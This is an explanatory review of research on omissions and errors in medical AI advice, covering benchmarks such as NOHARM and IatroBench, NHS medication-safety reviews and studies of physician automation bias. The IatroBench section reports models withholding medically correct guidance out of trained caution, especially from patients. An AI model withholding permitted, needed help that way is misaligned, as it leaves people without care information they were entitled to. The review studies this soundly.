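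The weights of the appropriate recommendations add up to 8 + 8 + 1 = 17. The X-ray brings the answer's total weight to 18, so precision is 17/18, or 0.944. All the appropriate actions together weigh 41, so recall is 17/41, or 0.415. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.58. An ordinary average would be 0.68, but the harmonic mean stays closer to the lower number, so high precision can't fully make up for a serious omission.

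The grader gives half credit when an answer only partly covers an action. If the answer had included "monitor potassium" and earned half of the 24 points, recall would have risen to 29/41, or 71%, even if the doctor never looked up the result.

The weights affect the absolute scores a good deal. Wu and colleagues tried many combinations and chose 1, 8 and 24 because these kept the ranking of the models stable, so the weights don't mean that severe harm is exactly three times as bad as moderate harm. Nearly all the models had lower recall than precision.

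### Steps that an answer implies

Some of the answers scored as omissions may have implied the missing step. A specialist who writes "continue spironolactone" may assume that any doctor will check potassium, and a model trained on such text may write the same way. Wu and colleagues concede that their grader is very strict and often scores an implied step as omitted. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which both doctors and models may treat as outside their role, even though some of the instructions asked for a complete plan.

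They reply that the grader agreed closely with physicians who checked its work, and that any strictness lowered all systems' scores alike. Excluding whole categories of action, such as counselling, did not broadly change the rankings. They also suggest that some of these omissions are less the model's error than that of a clinician who follows the plan as though it were complete.

The grader's agreement with physicians supports the rankings more than the absolute rates, because they can agree on whether a step appears in the text even if the list requires too much. For a refill, though, the strict count is more useful, since an implied potassium check helps only a doctor who would have thought of it anyway.

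### IatroBench and answers that hold back

A model can also leave something out because its developer trained it to be cautious. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 60 scenarios in which the medically correct answer conflicts with that caution. Each answer received one score from 0 to 3 for harmful content and another from 0 to 4 for harmful omission. The average harmful content score ranged from 0.09 for GPT-5.2 to 0.61 for Mistral Large, and the average harmful omission score ranged from 0.79 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.28 for Llama 4 Maverick.

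Gringras wrote 22 of the scenarios twice, once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. In one, a patient can't see a new psychiatrist for six weeks and has ten days left of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the psychiatrist a schedule for reducing the dose, but told the patient to seek a temporary prescription. Five of the models left out more when the patient asked, by an average of 0.38 points.

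The sixth model, GPT-5.2, returned no text for 73 of the 220 doctors' questions but answered all of the patients' questions in the matched scenarios. Nearly all the blank replies had used up the maximum length that Gringras allowed, so the cause may have been a technical fault rather than a refusal. A blank reply would count as perfectly safe on a score that measures only harmful content.

Chatbots tell doctors more than they tell patients, but they still leave out some ordinary steps. Gringras separated the necessary actions that trigger a model's caution, such as giving the schedule, from ordinary ones that do not, such as warning against stopping suddenly. Five models covered 72.9% of the ordinary actions when a doctor asked, counting partial coverage as half, and about the same share when a patient asked. A potassium test belongs in this ordinary group. Coverage varied widely by model,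 with Claude Opus 4.6 at 87.6% and Llama 4 at 36.6%, but these figures come from only eight pairs of scenarios.

*IatroBench* has several weaknesses. One physician wrote all the scenarios and reference answers, and kept only scenarios that had made at least four models cautious in earlier trials, so the results don't describe everyday use. The doctor's and patient's versions differ in clinical details as well as in who is asking. Claude Opus 4.6 was the main grader, and it graded its own answers too. In those grades it had the largest gap between doctors and patients, 0.65 points, but that gap was only 0.06 under an independent grader, Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's grades still showed an average gap of 0.22 across the five models, most of it due to Llama 4.

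The two graders also differed on what counts as an omission. Of 551 answers in which Claude found some harmful omission, Gemini gave 477 a score of zero. The instructions seem to explain much of this. Gemini's instructions capped the score at 1 out of 4 for any answer that offered the user at least one practical way forward, however much else was missing. Two physicians using the same instructions agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. This weakens part of the reply from Wu and colleagues, because agreement between a grader and physicians can't show that both are looking for the right things.

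### Two rankings that disagree

If omissions are the main danger, a doctor might want to know which product leaves out the least, but studies disagree on whether clinical evidence tools or general-purpose models perform better. On NOHARM, the four clinical evidence tools had the lowest rates of severe error and, as a group, beat the four best general-purpose models under every set of instructions. A *Nature Medicine* study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, published on 12 June 2026, found the opposite. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

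| | NOHARM | *Nature Medicine* study |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Plans for 100 specialist consultations and 1,000 variants | Exam questions, open-ended health conversations and 100 real clinical questions |
| What earned a good score | Including needed actions and avoiding harmful ones | Correct exam answers, and ratings from AI graders or physicians |
| Clinical evidence tools | Four | Two |
| Leading group | Clinical evidence tools | General-purpose models |

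On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The questions are multiple-choice, so a model only picks an option, and its score can't show whether it would leave out a necessary check. OpenEvidence trailed by more on HealthBench, a set of open-ended health conversations, where it scored 62.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 88.0%.

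Both sets of questions are public. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the journal's reviewers objected that general-purpose models had trained on the answers. Wu and colleagues guarded against this by keeping 70% of their cases private. They also trained two models on the public cases to see how this would affect their scores. These two models scored almost perfectly on the public cases and much worse on the private ones, a pattern that none of the tested systems showed.

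After the reviewers' objection, Oermann and colleagues added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians from a group of 12 rated each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which product it came from. Two outside experts told Spichak that this was the most persuasive part of the study. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, also thought this test favoured the general-purpose models because their writing is more fluent. UpToDate's maker objected that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce the test, since the team published only some of the questions.

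These real questions are closer to what doctors type than NOHARM's consultations are. But completeness was only one of the four qualities rated. NOHARM's graders had a list of required steps, and a physician who rates an answer without one may miss the same step that the model missed.

On NOHARM, general-purpose models did better when the prompt asked for a complete plan, while the clinical evidence tools did worse. Wu and colleagues think the difference arises because the tools already contain carefully written instructions. A doctor who asks a general-purpose chatbot a question without requesting a complete plan is therefore likely to get a worse answer than the model can produce. Every system's scores fell when irrelevant details in a case changed, but those of the clinical evidence tools fell less.

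How the researchers accessed each product may matter as much. Wu and colleagues mostly used a direct software connection. Every system they tested both ways scored lower when they typed the cases in by hand, although the two rounds took place at slightly different times. OpenEvidence says it refused Oermann's group such a connection, so the group presumably used the ordinary product. If so, some of the disagreement may come from comparing two versions of OpenEvidence. Wu and colleagues also tested newer general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5, so weak competition is a less likely explanation for the clinical tools' lead.

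Both sides are open to accusations of bias. OpenEvidence alleges that Oermann's group wanted the connection in order to build a competing product, and it has asked the journal to retract the paper. Oermann stands by the results and says the authors made the required disclosures. In a similar test by Feng and colleagues, 149 physicians compared answers from OpenEvidence with those from Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 without knowing which system wrote each answer. Spichak describes a preprint, apparently this one, that ranked OpenEvidence first. OpenEvidence helped design and carry out the data collection for that test and paid the physicians.

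NOHARM is the better guide to omissions because it starts from what an answer should contain. Several of its authors have worked as consultants for Google, so their outside ties don't obviously favour the winners. But the lead it found for clinical evidence tools comes from long plans for difficult cases and may not hold for a one-line question about a dose. Adam Rodman, one of its senior authors, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model, although his own benchmark suggests using a clinical evidence tool for those cases.

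### Newer models

Companies now use NOHARM in their marketing. Doximity announced that its clinical evidence tool, Doximity Ask, had outperformed OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The paper supports the claim that clinical tools as a group outperform general-purpose models. But Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in severe error among the four clinical tools they tested, so first place among them may be due to chance.

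A different test, Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, covers the most recent general-purpose models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 68.8, but these differences are too small to rank the models. The benchmark measures how well models recognise which patients need urgent attention when they first describe their symptoms, so a model could do well on it and still leave out a routine blood test.

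OpenEvidence has also released four new models, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. One of them, Darwin, beat Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash on NOHARM in the company's own tests, but it is available only to institutional partners and researchers. Ordinary users can choose among the other three. Osler, the new default, answers in under five seconds. Sackett takes about 30 seconds and is more likely to ask for clarification. Snow spends about five minutes on a report for complex cases. A request for clarification might have brought up the missing potassium result, but a doctor with a quick question about a dose will probably stay on Osler.

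## Patient information the model lacks or misreads

A chatbot can miss the overdue potassium test because it lacks the date of the last test or doesn't use it. In the original case, the doctor typed two drug names, two doses, a diagnosis and an age, so the model didn't have the date. An assistant built into the health record might have the date and still not use it. For example, it might reply that the patient's potassium was normal at 4.6 mmol/L and both drugs could continue, when that result was real but 14 months old.

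More information would help in the original case. It wouldn't help the assistant, which already had what it needed.

### What a short question leaves out

Before advising on this renewal, a careful colleague would want the latest potassium and kidney results with their dates, a full list of the patient's drugs, including over-the-counter painkillers, and any recent illness that might have affected the kidneys. The doctor's question included none of this. Doctors leave such facts out because they are in a hurry, they forget that the model lacks what they know about the patient, or their employer tells them not to enter patient details.

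The potassium date was missing for a different reason. The doctor would have had to look it up before typing it, and looking it up would have solved the problem.

Exam questions don't test how a model handles missing patient information. According to *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), exam writers include all the information a question needs, whereas patients ask short questions that lack clinical context. A doctor's one-line question uses better vocabulary but may leave out the same context. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) suggests that models with the relevant medical knowledge sometimes fail because the question lacks the facts needed to choose between several plausible answers.

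### Whether models ask or answer anyway

A model could request a missing fact. Nobody appears to have tested this on refill questions, so the evidence comes from other tasks.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) is the closest test. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and gave the rest to four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Two clinicians independently rated 50 of the answers, counting an answer as suitably cautious if it acknowledged the gap, hedged or asked a question. One judged 52% suitably cautious and the other 70%. The remaining answers were confident, as though nothing were missing. AI graders were more lenient, passing between 66% and 84%.

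The study is small, and its single author works for a company. Some deletions removed nothing important. Among the 28 answers where Afrasyab judged that the missing text mattered clinically, the clinicians' figures were slightly lower, at 46% and 68%. Most of the cuts fell in the middle of a word, which could have alerted a model that something was missing in a way that a doctor's well-formed question about two doses would not.

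Models also differ in how readily they ask for missing information. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models 50 synthetic cases, each at four levels of completeness, and let them make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. At least two models chose differently in 137 of the 200 situations. With three-quarters of the evidence, Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis 92% of the time. Qwen 3.8 27B asked far more often, but it also asked in half the cases where it had all the evidence. A model can ask often and still be poor at recognising what is missing.

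A useful test is whether the missing fact could change the decision. *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) defines this test precisely using clinical scores. CHADS₂, for example, estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

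An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points, so no missing fact can change the decision. A patient who has high blood pressure but neither heart failure nor diabetes, and whose age and stroke history are unknown, could score anything from 1 to 4. In general, the decision is settled when S_min ≥ θ or S_max < θ, where S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest totals still possible and θ is the threshold. The refill decision is unsettled in the same sense, because a high potassium result could still change it however much the doctor types about doses and blood pressure.

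Watanabe and colleagues showed models pairs of cases, one settled and one not, and asked which was settled. They then added a relevant fact to the unsettled case that did not settle it. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 34.2% to 52.5%. At its highest reasoning setting, the rate rose only from 1.7% to 5.0%, a change that could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.5's error rate rose from 12.5% to 23.3% even at high reasoning. If the same thing happens in ordinary use, a doctor who adds the patient's latest blood pressure might make the model more confident about the renewal while the potassium result is still missing.

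According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but they rarely ask for clarification when answering it, and retrieved text makes them even less likely to ask. The study used general questions, but clinical evidence tools also rely on retrieval, so they should be tested for the same problem.

Even a model that must request information may stop asking too soon. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases in three rounds. The models obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when the genetic results needed to choose a treatment became available. Models that gathered more information tended to score higher, though this correlation doesn't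 prove that asking for more would have improved a particular model's answers. The models' written reasoning showed little sign of the problem, since 91% of what the researchers graded met a standard for high-quality clinical reasoning.

If a model doesn't ask about findings the doctor left out, it may in effect assume they are normal. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) tested that assumption on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases. Treating missing findings as normal placed 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. A program that tracked unknown values and asked only questions that could change the category was right 99.4% of the time. A program that asked for every missing value was equally accurate but asked about twice as many questions. A simulated clinician supplied the answers, and real doctors might not answer as readily. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot could ask about potassium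 without asking for every other missing value.

### Record summaries that drop a fact

Connecting the model to the record should supply the missing date, but doctors often read a summary of the record instead, and an AI-written summary can omit items. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and five invented statements. It also cites an evaluation of emergency department summaries by GPT-4, an older model, in which 47% contained omissions and 42% contained invented information.

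Lin and colleagues then built software to find omissions and tried it on Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of 25 hospital stays. For each summary, two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions the software found. On average, 5.6 of the ten were confirmed as clinically meaningful by at least one clinician. A hospital stay generates far more notes than a visit about knee pain, so summaries in primary care may omit less.

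Even a short summary could hide the age of the 71-year-old's test, simply by listing "potassium normal" without the date.

Models can also misread the additional context they are given. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026), which tested answers to patients' questions, found that richer context resolved some uncertainty but also led models to new conclusions that the facts did not support. Even when the instructions included warnings about known mistakes, 28.1% of answers from the best combination of model and context contained an error.

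### Medication reviews on NHS records

The most detailed evidence on how a model uses a patient's record comes from *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025), which drew on the records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. The researchers selected 300 patients, deliberately including many with complicated treatment, and excluded 23 because of poor data. They gave the model gpt-oss-120b the coded record of each of the remaining 277 patients in date order and asked it to list any medication safety problems and propose an action. An experienced clinician then marked the output.

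| What the model had to do | Patients | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a patient who had a problem | 206 | 206 (100%) |
| Clear a patient who had none | 71 | 59 (83.1%) |
| Identify every problem correctly | 206 | 121 (58.7%) |
| Propose the right action, having identified every problem | 121 | 71 (58.7%) |

The top two rows show high sensitivity and specificity, but the output was completely right for only 130 patients (46.9%), 71 with a problem and 59 without one. Those 71 were about a third of the patients who had a problem. In 28 cases, everything the model flagged was correct, but it missed something else the clinician found.

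Normand and colleagues found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five patterns:

| Pattern | Failures | What the model did | Why it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when the facts were uncertain | 51 | Advised a 32-year-old to stop the contraceptive pill at once because of a recorded pregnancy | The entry was five months old, so somebody needed to check whether the patient was still pregnant |
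| Following a guideline without adjusting for the patient | 49 | Advised restarting four heart drugs in a frail 80-year-old | Stopping them nine months earlier was appropriate near the end of life |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Advised stopping ramipril 1.25 mg as a duplicate of ramipril 2.5 mg | The intended dose was 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides |
| Factual error | 25 | Treated Monomil XL, a heart drug, as if it contained clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots | It contains isosorbide mononitrate |
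| Right goal, unsafe order of steps | 23 | Advised a woman with severe obesity to stop the pill and then discuss alternatives | She would have had no contraception in the meantime |

The pregnancy case most resembles the one in which the assistant relied on an old potassium result. In both, the model treated an old entry as current.

Of the 178 failures, 25 were factual errors. Normand and colleagues attribute the other 153 to poor reasoning about context, about six for every factual error, and argue that a larger medical library won't fix most of the failures. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the ratio depends on how they sorted the failures. They trace the 30 failures about how care works to a gap in the model's knowledge of British prescribing. If those 30 are counted as gaps in knowledge, the ratio falls to about two to one.

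The 153 also include both problems from the potassium case, and the study doesn't count them separately. A 39-year-old with type 1 diabetes had no insulin prescription on file, and the model urgently recommended starting insulin. The patient must already have been getting it, probably through a hospital clinic whose prescriptions did not appear in the record. A 95-year-old appeared to be taking two similar blood pressure drugs, ramipril and quinapril, and the model flagged a dangerous duplication, but a note in the record explained that ramipril was only a substitute until quinapril came back into stock.

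The clinician had the same incomplete records as the model but could still work out that someone else was supplying the insulin. More instructions might not have enabled the model to do the same. In the prompt, the researchers had already told it that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose and that it should consider whether a patient was near the end of life, yet it made both mistakes.

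If somebody had followed the advice without checking it, the researchers expected no harm from 48.3% of the failures, mild harm from 43.5% and moderate harm from 7.5%. They classed one failure as potentially severe because it advised immediately stopping verapamil in a patient who needed it to control a fast heart rate.

### One reviewer and a coded record

The perfect sensitivity is probably overstated. A single clinician judged every case after seeing the model's output, which makes agreement more likely. Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient to test its consistency. When it cleared a patient on one run, it cleared the same patient on only 62.9% of the others. From the ten runs, they calculated that the model should have agreed with the clinician on whether there was a problem in at most 87.8% of cases, but it agreed in 95.7%.

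Other limits probably made the model look worse. The records contained codes and some annotations on prescriptions but no free-text clinical notes, and they covered only part of the patients' hospital care. The prompt told the model to act decisively, and the model could not ask questions or consult a reference such as the British National Formulary, the standard UK guide to drugs. The highest-scoring model tested, gpt-oss-120b, is an open model from August 2025, so the study has no figures for the leading models of late 2026. A better model might avoid the mistake about Monomil XL, but it would still have no record of the insulin.

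The study also shows that a missing test isn't always an oversight. A prescribing safety rule flagged ten patients who were taking methotrexate, which can damage the liver, and had no recorded liver test. The clinician agreed that someone needed to act for only five of them.

### Why models look better on prepared cases

A Chinese benchmark from the same year produced much more favorable results. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) introduced RxBench, a set of questions about prescription errors, and tested language models and 27 pharmacists from three hospitals on 100 of them. The pharmacists had two hours and no reference books.

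| Type of question | Number | Best model | Pharmacists, average by grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct option | 51 | 94.1% | 83.3% to 90.2% |
| Several correct options | 10 | 80.0% | 20.0% to 23.3% |
| Written review of a prescription | 39 | 0.431 out of 1 | 0.245 to 0.322 |

The widest gap comes from only ten questions. The best model scored higher than the pharmacists in the written reviews, which are closest to real work, but received less than half the available marks.

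The cases came from training textbooks, and the reviewers rejected any with missing information. This makes the marking fair but removes the difficulty that caused so much trouble in the NHS study. A textbook case gives the relevant details and a prescription, whereas the typical patient in the English data had 666 recorded events, many years out of date. The format also made the task easier, since even the instructions for the written reviews listed 14 types of error to look for.

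One of the 14 is prescribing overlapping drugs without good reason. A model that has learned to spot this would do well on RxBench and might flag the two strengths of ramipril, as gpt-oss-120b did. None of the 14 is an overdue blood test, such as the 71-year-old's potassium test. The closest is a missing record of an allergy test for a drug that requires one.

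## How clinicians respond to wrong or incomplete advice

The NHS study graded a model's advice before anyone acted on it. In ordinary use, a clinician reads the advice first and may correct, follow or ignore it.

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses an older definition from psychology, in which people treat the machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias takes two forms: people follow wrong advice, or they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

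Psychologists call following wrong advice a commission error and missing something the advice left out an omission error. These terms are confusing here because they describe the clinician's response to the machine, not the treatment the patient receives. A doctor who withholds a needed drug because of a false warning has made a commission error, even though the patient has gone without the drug.

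In the potassium case, the chatbot might write that a 71-year-old on lisinopril and spironolactone needs no more blood tests, and a doctor who believed it would be following wrong advice. The doctor could also miss a problem by not opening the blood results, if a confident answer about doses and dizziness made them seem unnecessary.

A doctor can rely on a machine without being biased. For example, a doctor who accepts that 20 mg is a usual dose of lisinopril is trusting the chatbot on a point where it is very likely right and any reference book would confirm the answer. The opposite mistake to overreliance is ignoring good advice, such as reading a recommendation to test potassium and signing the refill without ordering the test.

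It is hard to say whether the doctor in the original case showed automation bias. Without a chatbot to ask, the doctor might have checked the potassium result. But clinicians at the Mayo Clinic, working without a chatbot, approved about four in five of the requests that had something out of date, so this doctor might have signed anyway. To separate the two explanations, an experiment needs to include people making the same decisions without the chatbot.

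### When prescribing alerts fail

In an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, 120 students in the last two years of medical school in Australia used simulated prescribing software to order the drugs listed for nine invented patients. Each list contained one prescribing error, such as a harmful dose or a dangerous interaction. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

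For three of the patients, the software gave correct alerts. For another three it gave none, and the students knew this. For the last three it missed the real error and warned against a safe drug instead. Throughout, the students could open a standard drug reference from the prescribing screen. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check.

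| Alerts | Students missed the real error | Students withheld a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped the students a lot, but when the software failed, they missed 28.7 percentage points more errors than they did with no software. They had the same drug reference in all three conditions, so the increase suggests that many had left the checking to the software.

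Wrong alerts increased missed drug interactions more than missed dose errors. Students missed 28 interactions without alerts and 60 with wrong alerts, while missed dose errors rose from 55 to 72. The analysis included about 10% more scenarios with wrong alerts, which explains little of the difference. Perhaps an odd dose looks wrong by itself, whereas noticing an interaction, such as the one between lisinopril and spironolactone, requires thinking about both drugs together.

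The few students who overrode correct alerts often said that the patient already took the drug or that the dose was the usual one. A doctor could easily reason the same way about a refill.

In each scenario where the software missed the real error, it also gave a false warning, which may have distracted the students or persuaded them that the software was working. This makes the study a flawed test of missing alerts, because the students might have responded differently if the software had stayed silent. These scenarios do resemble a chatbot answer that warns about dizziness but leaves out potassium.

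The students were also inexperienced, and only seven had any training in electronic prescribing. Without alerts, the group missed nearly half the errors, so practising doctors would probably do better. No patient was at risk. Interruptions made no measurable difference, but the half-finished order stayed on the screen, so students could see where they had stopped. A doctor returning from a conversation about knee pain may not have that cue.

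The students could also find each error by comparing the facts on the screen with the drug reference, whereas the doctor in the potassium case has to notice that a fact is missing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people miss prescribing errors when software does not flag them, but weaker evidence that they miss overdue tests.

Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which highly accurate automation made people more prone to automation bias. If the same applies to chatbots, doctors will catch a smaller share of the chatbots' mistakes as the models become more accurate.

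### A trial with planted errors

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors respond to wrong advice from an LLM. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o alongside ordinary references.

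Half the physicians received GPT-4o's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

Three physicians graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each answer came from. Scores averaged 84.9% with unchanged advice and 73.3% with planted errors. The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians who received planted errors also chose the correct diagnosis as their leading one less often, by an adjusted 18.3 percentage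 points.

The average probably understates the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. Three of the six cases had no planted error, so if the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the errors could not have misled the rest.

However, the comparison group received good advice rather than no advice. A physician who spotted a planted error and rejected the recommendation still had to solve the case without the help the other group received. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect lost help rather than automation bias. Lyell and colleagues could separate the two because their students also worked without alerts.

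The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training reduced the problem, only that the training didn't remove it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested whether warning signals help, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

The trial provides little evidence about how clinicians respond to omissions. The researchers inserted errors into the advice, so an alert reader had something to object to. The score covered next steps, such as ordering a test, but combined them with diagnostic quality. Noticing that an otherwise correct answer lacks a necessary check is a different task, and perhaps a harder one.

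The trial also cannot show how often patients would be harmed. The physicians could not question a patient or check a record, and their mistakes would not hurt anyone. GPT-4o is now an old model, but its age matters less here than in most studies because the researchers chose the errors themselves.

### Citations, explanations and timing

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on questions they answered both unaided and with an LLM's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the LLM. When a physician's own answer was wrong and the model's was right, the physician switched to the correct answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time.

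The answers that carried supporting citations produced a striking pattern:

| Physicians' response | Without a supporting citation | With a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's correct answer | 34% | 77% |
| Resisted the model's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

Citations apparently made physicians more willing to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was right. Some of the difference may come from the questions, if the model found citations more easily for some than for others. The result is still a concern for clinical evidence tools, which routinely attach citations. An answer about the dose of spironolactone can also have a genuine citation that supports every sentence and still omit the need to check potassium.

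Explaining an AI's recommendations does not reliably keep clinicians from being misled by wrong ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Researchers quoted in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, found that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before making up their own minds. A doctor who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug during a visit will often see its answer before forming an opinion.

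### Good advice that doctors leave out

Wu and colleagues documented the opposite failure in their randomised study of 101 US physicians, nearly all from internal, family or emergency medicine. Each physician wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases, under three conditions:

- for two cases, web search and reference works but no AI;
- for two, a chat window connected to GPT-5.4;
- for two, any resource they liked, including AI.

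The researchers varied the order of the conditions, and the automatic grader scored all 606 plans against the experts' lists of actions.

Physicians wrote better plans when they had GPT-5.4 or when they could use any resource. But the gains were modest, and the assisted physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone. The chat transcripts help explain why, since GPT-5.4 had often raised appropriate actions that the physicians left out of their plans.

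Many physicians hardly used the assistant. The transcripts cover 222 cases and 72 of the 101 physicians, who sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. Those who sent more messages did not write better plans. Wu and colleagues found a wider gap between plans written with and without AI when they sorted the plans by actual use, but they caution that the physicians who chose to use AI, or the cases they used it for, may have differed in other ways.

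As with the models' answers, the strict grader may have counted a step as missing when the physician left it out because it seemed too obvious to type, not because they rejected it. That could explain part of the gap between physicians and models, because a model can write out routine steps without effort. It seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the instructions asked physicians for a complete plan.

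Wu and colleagues also calculated how physicians would have scored if they had added every GPT-5.4 recommendation to their own plans. The combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's advice alone, even though the score penalises inappropriate recommendations.

Encouragingly, the physicians filled some gaps in GPT-5.4's advice. The combined plans could beat that advice only because the physicians had contributed appropriate actions it lacked, although they may have thought of these before opening the chat. A routine refill also gives a doctor less reason to look for something missing than these puzzling cases did.

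*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial, found a similar gap between doctors and a model. The 25 physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic score of 76%, compared with 74% for the 25 who had only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the physicians wrote their own, so some of the gap may be due to weaker prompts rather than physicians disregarding GPT-4's answers.

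More recent evidence is more favorable to doctors working with LLMs. According to *AI Consilium*, meta-analyses published in 2026 found that clinicians with LLM help did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied widely, and the average may be too high if negative studies went unpublished.

### Prescribing for real patients

Higher scores on written plans may not mean better treatment. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, health workers wrote a plan for each patient and then got feedback from an LLM. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients and were very satisfied with the advice. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes also preferred the assisted plans.

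But physicians on site, who evaluated and treated the same patients, saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. They judged the plans without knowing which ones the LLM had influenced. With the LLM's help, the health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more negative tests for urinary infection and anaemia.

The health workers seem to have been much more willing to act on advice than the physicians in the NOHARM study. One possible reason is that they received feedback on a plan they had already written, whereas many of the physicians barely used an optional chat window. The academic reviewers also saw a benefit that the doctors who saw the patients mostly did not, which weakens the case for judging these tools by reviewing notes.

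In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM running on a hospital's own computers is a feasible and useful aid for pharmacists reviewing prescriptions. How often prescribers notice a check the model left out is a different question. No published trial appears to have given prescribers a chatbot answer that lacked a necessary monitoring test and counted how many ordered the test.

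### The clinician as a filter

Hospitals often rely on a clinician to review what a model produces. This works only if people review effectively and consistently, which AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, notes is not always the case. A good reviewer has to reject wrong advice and accept right advice, and greater caution can help with the first but hurt the second. In the study of 46 physicians, the physicians were more resistant to wrong answers when these lacked supporting citations, but they also ignored most of the correct answers without citations.

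A simple formula shows how these tendencies combine. Let a be the percentage of decisions in which the doctor alone would be wrong and the model is right, and b the percentage in which the doctor would be right and the model is wrong. If the doctor adopts correct advice at rate r and resists wrong advice at rate s, the change in accuracy is roughly

r × a − (1 − s) × b.

Suppose a is 20 and b is 5. With the rates from the study of 46 physicians, 0.643 and 0.646, the doctor gains 12.9 points from good advice and loses 1.8 to bad advice, for a net gain of about 11. A doctor who accepted everything would do even better, gaining 15 points. If the two percentages were reversed, the first doctor would lose about 4 points and the second would lose 15. (The percentages are invented, and in practice a doctor's willingness to accept advice would probably change as the model became less reliable.)

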